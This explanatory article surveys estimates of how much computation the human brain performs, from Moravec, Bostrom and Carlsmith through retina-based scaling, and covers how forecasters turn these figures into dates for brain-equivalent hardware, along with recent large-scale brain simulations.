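# Forecasts of brain-equivalent computing and the speed of early AI systems

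## What brain-equivalent computing means and how its date is calculated

Brain-equivalent computing is hardware that can perform as much useful computation per second as a human brain, at a stated price. Forecasters have tried to date its arrival since at least the late 1980s, hoping the date would also hint at when machines could think as well as people. In the simplest method, they estimate how much computation a brain performs, then extend the trend in computer hardware to find the year it reaches that figure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used this method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, as did the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

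Some forecasters also expected hardware to keep improving after it matched the brain, so a program that thought at human speed on the first adequate machine would think faster on machines sold a few years later, and might take in more information at once.

The argument began as a minority view. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his advisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec's first rough count put the brain at about a trillion (10¹²) switching operations a second, while the computers AI researchers used performed about a million (10⁶). By that count, the computers were six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) too slow.

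### Units, running and training

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and put the brain at about 100 million MIPS. Newer estimates mostly use FLOP/s, the number of floating point operations (FLOP) a computer performs each second. A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The two units do not convert exactly, since many instructions move or compare data instead of doing arithmetic. Counting each instruction as one FLOP gives roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for Moravec's estimate.

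Besides fast arithmetic, a computer needs enough memory and the ability to move data quickly. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), assumes for simplicity that both are always adequate. In practice, a machine with enough FLOP/s may be unable to do the job because it falls short on one of them. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its connection strengths, and so had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

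The classic forecasts concern run-time compute, the computation per second needed to operate a finished system. A system that learns also needs training compute, the total computation spent on producing it. Training usually takes far more computation than a single use. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. The V100, a processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, could in principle label 10,000 pictures a second with this network. Training the network on the same processor would take about 28 hours at full speed. Training takes more computation because it involves running the system over and over. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played nearly five million games against itself.

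An estimate of the brain's computing power therefore bears directly on how much computing power is needed to run an AI, but only indirectly on how much is needed to make one. Moravec recognized this distinction early, pointing out that every animal has to learn for itself, whereas engineers can copy what one robot has learned into another. A supercomputer at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a computer that fits in a robot, could do the learning once, and thousands of cheap robots could then use the result.

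### What "equivalent" could mean

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why the word "equivalent" is a problem. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and you know of only one similar bridge. If that bridge is also brick, you can count its bricks and be confident that the total, say 100,000, is enough. You still won't know the minimum, because a better design might use far fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the work of that much steel, and again arrive at a number that is enough. But the question of how many bricks are *equivalent* to the steel bridge has no answer until someone explains what the comparison is for.

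Carlsmith estimates how much computing would suffice for any cognitive task a brain can perform. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. If he is right, the minimum needed is no higher than that, but it could be much lower. How much lower depends on the most efficient possible algorithms, which nobody knows, and the brain is poor evidence of how efficient they could be. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with close to maximal efficiency while using most of its resources. That would bring the sufficient amount and the minimum close together, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

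Copying the brain's inner workings is a different project, and the computing power it requires depends on how detailed the copy is. Carlsmith illustrates this with an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502, running the video game Donkey Kong. To play the game the way the 6502 does, an engineer could simulate every transistor, simulate only the logic gates, or keep the overall architecture but redesign the circuit that adds numbers. These options could require different numbers of FLOP/s, and no fact about the chip determines which level of detail is right. Estimates for the brain by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which Carlsmith cites, range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of neurons in populations to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

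The computing needed to simulate a device in detail can also greatly overstate how much computing the device does. A transistor-level simulation of a V100, for example, would take far more than the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the V100 itself performs. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does. It may likewise need orders of magnitude more computing than an AI that performs the same tasks by other means.

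Early forecasters did not always make clear which of these quantities they meant. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec rated animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behaviour, which suggests the minimum. But he derived his figure for the brain from existing robot-vision programs, which can at best show how much computing is enough. His equivalence also holds in only one direction. A computer of 100 million MIPS might imitate a person, but a person working through a computer's instructions manages less than a millionth of a MIPS.

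For predicting AI, the most relevant number is arguably the FLOP/s that the first human-built system to match the brain will actually use. Carlsmith leans towards this view, while noting that this number depends on what engineers manage to find as well as on what is possible in principle. In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), the research group AI Impacts describes a trade-off in which software better than the brain's could make up for weaker hardware, and stronger hardware could make up for worse software. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before brain-equivalent computing, or well after it. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in a passage that AI Impacts quotes in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

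### Whose computer, and at what price

Even if forecasters agree on the brain's computing power, their dates depend on the budget they assume for matching it. They have used at least three different budgets, and people who compare the dates often miss the difference.

The most generous budget is that of the world's largest computer. In 1998 such machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough to match a human brain. But he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine for one artificial person while millions of "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. Bostrom likewise allowed up to ten more years for researchers working on general AI to get computers of that class.

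The gap between the most powerful computers and the ones researchers use can last a long time. According to Moravec, AI groups used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS for three decades.

A stricter test asks when a machine costs no more per hour than a skilled worker. AI Impacts defines human-level hardware in roughly this way and puts human labour at about $100 an hour. Hardware that runs day and night for three years, a typical working life, could then cost $2.6 million upfront and still match the worker. (The sum covers the purchase of the hardware and leaves out electricity.)

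The strictest common threshold is a computer that costs about $1,000. Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per $1,000 in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Moravec chose the same price, but his reasoning does not really support it. He argued that nobody would have an economic reason to build humanlike machines until they were cheaper than people, and offered $1,000 for the machine's brain as an example of a low enough price. Spread over three years of continuous running, $1,000 comes to about four cents an hour, so a machine could undercut a $100-an-hour worker long before its price fell that low.

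### From a gap to a date

The calculation itself needs three numbers. H is the required price-performance, meaning the FLOP/s of a brain divided by the number of dollars in the budget. C is the price-performance that hardware offers now. R is the factor by which it grows each year, so R = 1.4 means 40% more computing per dollar every year. After T years a dollar buys C × Rᵀ. Brain-equivalent computing arrives when that equals H, and solving for T gives:

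**T = log(H/C) / log(R)**

For example, if hardware is a hundred times too expensive, H/C is 100. If price-performance doubles every two years, R is the square root of two, or about 1.41. The logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1.41 is about 0.15, so T is a little over 13 years.

If the estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times too low, the true gap is a thousandfold and T rises to about 20 years, which delays the date by less than seven years. The delay would be the same if the original gap had been a millionfold, because T depends on the logarithm of the gap, so each extra factor of ten adds the same number of years. Bostrom used the faster doubling times of the 1990s, 12 to 18 months, and concluded that a tenfold higher figure for the brain would add only "three to five years". This is why forecasters were willing to work with such rough estimates of the brain.

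The date tolerates errors in the estimates only if the errors are small and growth is fast. The range Carlsmith finds plausible for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, or about 27 years at a two-year doubling. Slower growth makes any error shift the date by more years. AI Impacts put R, the yearly growth factor, between 1.16 and 1.78. A tenfold error shifts the date by four years at 1.78 and by more than fifteen at 1.16.

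The choice of budget matters just as much because it enters the formula through H. The table shows how long after the first threshold the others would be reached, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and a two-year doubling time.

| Threshold | Budget | Required FLOP/s per dollar | Delay after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest machine, at late-1990s prices | $20 million | 5 × 10⁷ | none |
| Same hourly cost as a skilled worker | $2.6 million | about 4 × 10⁸ | about 6 years |
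| Consumer-priced machine | $1,000 | 10¹² | about 29 years |

Two forecasters could therefore agree about the brain and about hardware trends and still publish dates a generation apart. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that Carlsmith uses for comparison, cost about $1 billion including its development. A budget of that size would move the date in the top row another eleven years earlier.

AI Impacts applied the formula to real inputs in 2017, using the hourly-wage threshold. It estimated the brain's computing power at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At $2.6 million, that gives an H of 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, and AI Impacts took C to be 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ in the same units. The result was −14 to 41 years, where a negative number means the date had already passed. AI Impacts warned against reading much into the width of that interval, because it had combined several ranges that were already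 vague. Much of the width comes from the growth rate. Both ends of the interval assume the slowest growth, 16% a year. With the fastest, 78%, the same values of H and C give a range of only about −4 to 11 years.

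## Estimating the brain's computation from neurons and synapses

Most estimates of the brain's computing power start from a count of the signals that pass between its nerve cells, or neurons. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which forecasters usually round up to 100 billion. A neuron receives signals mainly through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron produces a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels down the axon to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At each synapse, the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarize the size of this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight.

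Carlsmith calls this approach the mechanistic method. In its simplest form it multiplies four numbers:

**operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per spike at a synapse**

He lists nine estimates from 1989 to 2017 that use variations of this calculation, with results ranging from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second. They differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they assume. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because an error in the basic approach would make all nine wrong.

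### Bostrom's figure and Carlsmith's range

Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at every synapse, and 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second. He counted each bit as one operation and rounded the total to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower.

Carlsmith used ranges of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses for the whole brain, 0.1 to 1 spike a second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The table compares the two calculations, and "middle" in it means halfway in orders of magnitude.

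| | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Middle of Carlsmith's range | Bostrom's figure divided by the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 |
| Spikes per second | 100 | 0.1 to 1 | about 0.3 | about 300 |
| Operations per spike | 5 | 1 to 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 250 |

The difference in firing rate explains almost all of the gap, since the other two differences nearly cancel out. If Bostrom had used Carlsmith's rate and kept his other numbers, he would have estimated between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

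Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the average neuron fires far less often. Recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and even these may be too high, because recording methods tend to oversample the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of the neurons in the cat's visual cortex hardly fire at all.

The brain's limited energy supply is a stronger reason to expect low firing rates. Lennie estimated in 2003, in a calculation Carlsmith relies on, that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if every assumption is chosen to minimize the energy used per spike. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Some experts Carlsmith consulted still used rates of 1 to 10. If the true average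 were 10, the top of Carlsmith's range would be ten times higher, but Lennie's estimates would be too low by one or two orders of magnitude.

Bostrom's 100 signals a second makes more sense as a program's update rate. In a note to his calculation, he equates it with a time resolution of 10 milliseconds, so his figure also fits a program that updates every synapse 100 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one update per millisecond, such a program would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second on Carlsmith's synapse counts, and each update would take at least one operation. Carlsmith counts operations only for spikes that arrive. He regards the waste on idle synapses as an engineering problem, not as part of what the brain does.

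The number of operations per spike is harder to estimate. The lowest estimate is a single addition, in which the program adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this, since the estimates he cites put the precision of synapses and membrane voltages at about 7 bits or less. Bostrom's 5 bits per signal fits those estimates, but he counted five operations where Carlsmith counts one at his low end.

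A single addition leaves out how a spike's effect changes over time. The channels it opens in the receiving cell take a while to close, and Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith also cites, estimates that following this response over 20 milliseconds takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's high end of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves some room for anything else the simple model misses.

### What goes on inside a neuron

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, so this cost might look negligible. But a program that checks every neuron each millisecond makes 1,000 checks a second on a cell that may fire once in that time or not at all, and this roughly makes up for the smaller number of cells. The total then depends on how elaborate a model of the neuron the program uses. Carlsmith compares several:

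| Model of one neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking neuron | 13 per ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the currents of ions through the membrane | 120 per 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate a detailed model of a cortical neuron | 10⁷ per ms | about 10²¹ |

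His best guess is that running the Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron would be more than enough. Simpler models have done fairly well at predicting spikes. One correctly predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell (the main excitatory cell of the cortex) and 82% of an interneuron's. However, that test used cells in a dish, and the experimenters injected current at random. In many such tests, experimenters inject the current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, the part of the neuron most likely to need a more complicated model.

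Dendrites can do more than carry inputs to the cell body for the neuron to add up, which is all they do in simple models. Inputs can interact on the way, so that their combined effect differs from their sum, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own. One set of measurements in living animals found that dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a limit to how much computation dendrites could add. Dendrites branch like a tree, and each branch combines only its own inputs, so the number of separate combining steps cannot exceed the number of inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 FLOP, and one nonlinear step at the end (a step whose output is not proportional to its input) takes another 10, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add 100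 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step, the branches take 1,100 FLOP and the cell body another 20, for a total of 1,120. The branched neuron can compute more interesting things with about 11% more FLOP. Even with one nonlinear step for every input, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

Carlsmith points out that this argument has a gap because it compares the branched neuron with one that processes all its inputs at every time step, whereas his own estimate counts computation only for spikes, which are much rarer than time steps. If a program had to recompute 100 branches per neuron every millisecond, the total could rise a hundredfold.

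Beniaguev and colleagues produced the most striking evidence for a high figure in 2020. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Accurate predictions required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the middle of Carlsmith's range. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. When they removed its effects from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

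The 10²¹ estimate may be too high. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. Their network also had to predict the neuron's voltage and the timing of individual spikes, and nobody knows whether the brain's abilities depend on that much precision. Predicting a neuron's output may also take far more computation than the neuron itself performs, just as simulating a V100 transistor by transistor would take far more than the V100 performs.

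As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron a task that such a network can learn, like recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it would work.

### Timing, learning and other signals

If the brain relies on the exact moment of each spike, a simulation needs finer time steps and therefore more operations. Some senses clearly depend on timing, such as the hearing barn owls use to locate sounds. Bostrom acknowledged that moving from 10-millisecond to 1-millisecond steps would multiply his total by ten, but he did not change it because he thought his other inputs were too high. Carlsmith guesses that in many parts of the brain only the average rate of firing matters. One reason is that when Izhikevich and Edelman added a single spike to a large simulated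 network, its whole pattern of firing changed within half a second. Real brains face random disturbances of that size all the time and keep working, so they probably do not rely on very precise patterns everywhere.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate. Synaptic weights change with the past activity of the neurons on both sides of the synapse, over a range of timescales, and neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones. A synapse whose weight changes between spikes may need computation even when no spike arrives, so an estimate that counts only spikes could be too low. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is meant to cover learning as well as ordinary signalling.

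The estimate also assumes that everything else in the brain requires little computation by comparison. Neurons release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and affect many cells, some neurons exchange current directly, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also take part in processing. Carlsmith finds it plausible that none of this adds much to the total, but says it is not at all clear.

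### Reasons the figure could be lower

Estimates based on counting spikes assume that each spike does separate work. Bostrom thought this unlikely, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the background noise. If so, a program could replace a group of, say, 1,000 neurons with something much simpler that does the same job. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, which he derived from the retina, implies only 1,000 operations a second per neuron. But engineers would first have to understand what each group does, and Bostrom conceded that they might learn this only after building a human-level AI without this simplification.

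Carlsmith describes a locust neuron whose function biologists understand. It helps the locust avoid collisions, and the complicated electrical events in its dendrites and cell body seem to carry out a few ordinary mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. A computer could do those operations directly, without simulating the cell.

Simulating the brain's noise probably adds little computation. A spike that reaches a synapse triggers the release of a chemical only some of the time, and a program can imitate this by drawing random numbers from a simple distribution. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed, considered it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

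Two other experts argued from evolution. The earliest neurons presumably did something very simple, and neurons in the human brain do not look very different from those of simple animals. On this view, evolution made brains cleverer by rearranging and multiplying simple parts, not by packing a lot of computation into each one. De Schutter drew the opposite conclusion because he thought evolution works by adding complexity rather than by simplifying.

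Some experts also inferred that a neuron's computation should be simple from the limited amount of information it receives and sends. But a small input and output cannot by themselves rule out a large amount of computation in between. For example, RSA-240 is a number only about 800 bits long, yet finding its prime factors took the equivalent of around 900 years of computing on a single processor core.

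### Carlsmith's overall verdict

Carlsmith finds the considerations favoring lower numbers stronger than those favoring higher ones. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

These two statements are compatible with a sizeable chance that the requirement lies between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹. If price-performance doubles every two years, it would take about 40 years to improve by those six orders of magnitude. Scaling up Beniaguev and colleagues' network gives a figure right at the upper boundary.

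The probabilities are also personal judgments. Carlsmith, who is not a neuroscientist, consulted more than 30 experts, and warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures. Much of their disagreement was about the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had worked and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence that any of it could safely be left out. Experiments can't yet settle the matter, because nobody knows what tasks most brain circuits perform or can therefore check whether simplified versions still perform them.

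More recent estimates have not replaced his range. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They simulated small clusters of neurons arranged in a sphere, some with only five or ten cells, and extrapolated from a theory of how such clusters might store and process information. Their estimate implies that the brain reaches up to 79% of the maximum energy efficiency that physics allows, which they take as support for the estimate. But Carlsmith cites an older estimate that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy, so the implied efficiency seems more like a reason to doubt Ma and Guo's figure.

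### Emulation as the demanding case

The estimates so far concern matching what the brain can do, but whole brain emulation sets a stricter standard. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. It contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions.

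In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computation required at several levels of detail, including 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²⁵ for a model that includes the cell's metabolism, and 10²⁷ for one that tracks the states of protein complexes. When they informally polled a workshop, the consensus fell between the first two of these levels, though the attendees were not a random sample. Carlsmith notes that the 10¹⁸ figure does not seem to follow from the method the roadmap uses for its other levels.

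For brains the size of a mammal's, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the speed of the connections between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power. Bostrom had expected processing speed to become the limit long before memory did, because he reasoned that a synapse needs about one byte of memory but handles 100 signals a second. With his 5 operations per signal, that means 500 operations a second per byte of memory. At Carlsmith's firing rates, the ratio falls to between 0.5 and 5, and modern machines have far more speed per byte than that. The memory requirement is about 500 terabytes either way.

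A lack of data limits brain emulation more than hardware does. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. The cost of mapping the wiring has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first complete map, of the worm *C. elegans*, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how strongly each synapse acts.

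### The large simulations of 2025 and 2026

Researchers can already simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain if each neuron is simple, or far fewer neurons in much more detail. The table lists three completed simulations.

| | Mouse cortex, 2025 | Digital Brain, 2024 | CerebroSim, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 14,012 graphics processors | LineShine, 18,432 nodes |
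| Neurons | 9 million | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Sustained speed | about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | – | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |

The mouse simulation is the most detailed of the three. The Allen Institute led the project with Japanese partners. Writing for the institute, Dueweke (2025) describes a model of the whole cortex in 86 connected regions. It divides each neuron's branches into many compartments and tracks the voltage and the flow of ions in each. The team simulated the cortex at rest, not performing a task. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, called human models a long-term goal. The run used more than 90% of Fugaku to simulate about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain has. Simulating a human brain at the same level of detail and the same speed would take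 nearly 10,000 such machines.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made the opposite trade-off on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They modelled each neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its charge reaches a threshold. They used brain scans to set how many neurons went into each small region and how likely regions were to connect. The simulation sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it ran on.

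The low percentage fits what Zanichelli and colleagues write about bottlenecks. Messages between processors in the simulation averaged 357 bytes, while network links of this kind usually reach full capacity only with messages of several thousand bytes. To fit in memory, the full model also required at least 4,608 nodes, which together hold about 2.7 million gigabytes. Feng and colleagues developed a way to save memory by regenerating synapses from a random-number formula whenever they are needed to deliver a spike, much as Izhikevich had done in his simulation. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth.

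The most useful number for comparing these machines with a living brain would be the seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity. Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing but not how much brain activity they simulated in that time, so we can't calculate their slowdown. Dueweke gives no computing time for the mouse cortex.

Setting up a network of this size is a substantial job. When Feng and colleagues included start-up and shutdown in their timings, their program's scaling efficiency on the full machine fell from 91% to 77%. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) is about this setup stage. Showing that a program can construct a huge network, or that it scales well in tests, makes a full-size run plausible but does not count as a completed run.

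Even a completed run with 86 billion neurons does not do what a person's brain does. In a living brain, the synaptic weights hold much of what the person has learned. CerebroSim draws them at random from a normal distribution, so its network contains no learned information, and it can't gain any because the weights never change during the run. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they judged the biological evidence too thin to set its parameters across a whole brain. Random background input stands in for some of the activity the model does not explain. In a sample of 5,638 neurons, the network produced plausible-looking firing patterns under both normal and epileptic conditions, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners measure.

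LineShine's nodes have a combined peak of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, some 2,700 times the amount that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Computing power also does not seem to have been the main obstacle to simulating the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported models that reproduce specific behaviours.

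## Estimating it from the retina, energy and communication

Nobody knows how much of the detail inside a neuron an estimate has to include, so forecasters have looked for methods that don't depend on the answer. Some take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, work out how much computing the job needs, and scale the result up to the whole brain. Others start from the brain's energy supply, which limits how much it can compute, or compare how fast brains and computers move information.

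### Moravec's retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a good part to start from because biologists understand it unusually well and roboticists have written programs for similar tasks. It has about 100 million neurons, but its output leaves through only about a million of them, the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, signalling either an edge (a difference in brightness across the patch) or motion (a change over time). Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and he took the retina to process about ten images a second. That gives

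**1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second**

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gave Moravec his 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

This method requires no theory of how neurons work internally, but it requires a full list of what the retina does, and Moravec's list was incomplete. Carlsmith notes that the retina also anticipates motion, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to different light levels and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. The retina's weight is also uncertain. Moravec later put it at 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar's estimate is 0.4 grams. Using Sarpeshkar's estimate reduces the scaling factor from 100,000 to about 4,000 and the total for the brain to about 4 × 10¹².

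Moravec checked his result against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special-purpose chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and the same argument would work for almost any larger estimate of the brain's speed. If the brain performed 10¹⁷ operations a second, Kasparov's efficiency would have to be one in 30,000.

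Moravec's other check compared memory with speed. Computers had long come with about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and 100 trillion synapses storing a byte each would hold 100 million megabytes, which matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. He explained that the ratio held for computers because customers want machines that can run through their whole memory in about a second, a comfortable interval for a human user. He also listed machines that depart from it, such as video processors. The match is therefore weak evidence about brains.

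### Newer models of the retina

Moravec estimated the computing needed to perform the retina's function. Neuroscientists have since trained neural networks on a more exacting task, predicting when individual ganglion cells will fire. Carlsmith bases new estimates on two of these networks.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, close to the retina's own reliability of 0.8. Predicting one cell's output for one second takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Most of that computation is in the first layer, which many cells can share, so Carlsmith divides the total among 2,500 cells and gets about 10⁷ FLOP/s for each. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells and a different kind of network, which captured about 80% of the explainable variation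 in firing. Carlsmith estimates that this network needs 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, assuming the cells share no computation.

These networks would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same retina. The table shows all three estimates scaled up to the whole brain in several ways.

| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From Maheswaranathan's 10¹³ | From Batty's 10¹⁴ |
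|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Researchers disagree about which basis is right. Anders Sandberg preferred neuron count, because the retina's tissue is structured differently from the rest of the brain's. Moravec defended mass and volume, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and that evolution can shrink neurons without changing the total energy and materials required.

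The neural networks together imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain, but Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that the requirement is high. The compute needed per cell depends heavily on how many cells can share a network. If Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network served only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, each cell would need about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, and the estimates based on it would rise 200-fold. No one has shown that the networks need to be so large, either. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels, while the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 can handle ten much larger colour images a second with about half as much.

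The true figure could also be higher than these models suggest. Neither network adapts to changing light, and both were trained on a narrow range of images. Circuits in the cortex also have more connections and more feedback loops than those in the retina, and they probably change more with learning. Moravec expected the opposite bias. He argued that because vision is so important to animals, the retina has probably evolved to do more computation for its size than average brain tissue.

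### The visual cortex

In principle, the same method works for the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. Neural networks can sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people can, and they resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Units in their early layers detect edges at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, which handles the early stages of vision. Researchers have also used such networks to design images that make neurons in a later area, V4, fire faster than they naturally would.

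An efficient classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten images a second. If labelling images were all the work done by a region that makes up 1% of the brain, the whole brain would need 10¹² FLOP/s. If it were only 1% of the region's work, the total would be 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and if it were 0.01%, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

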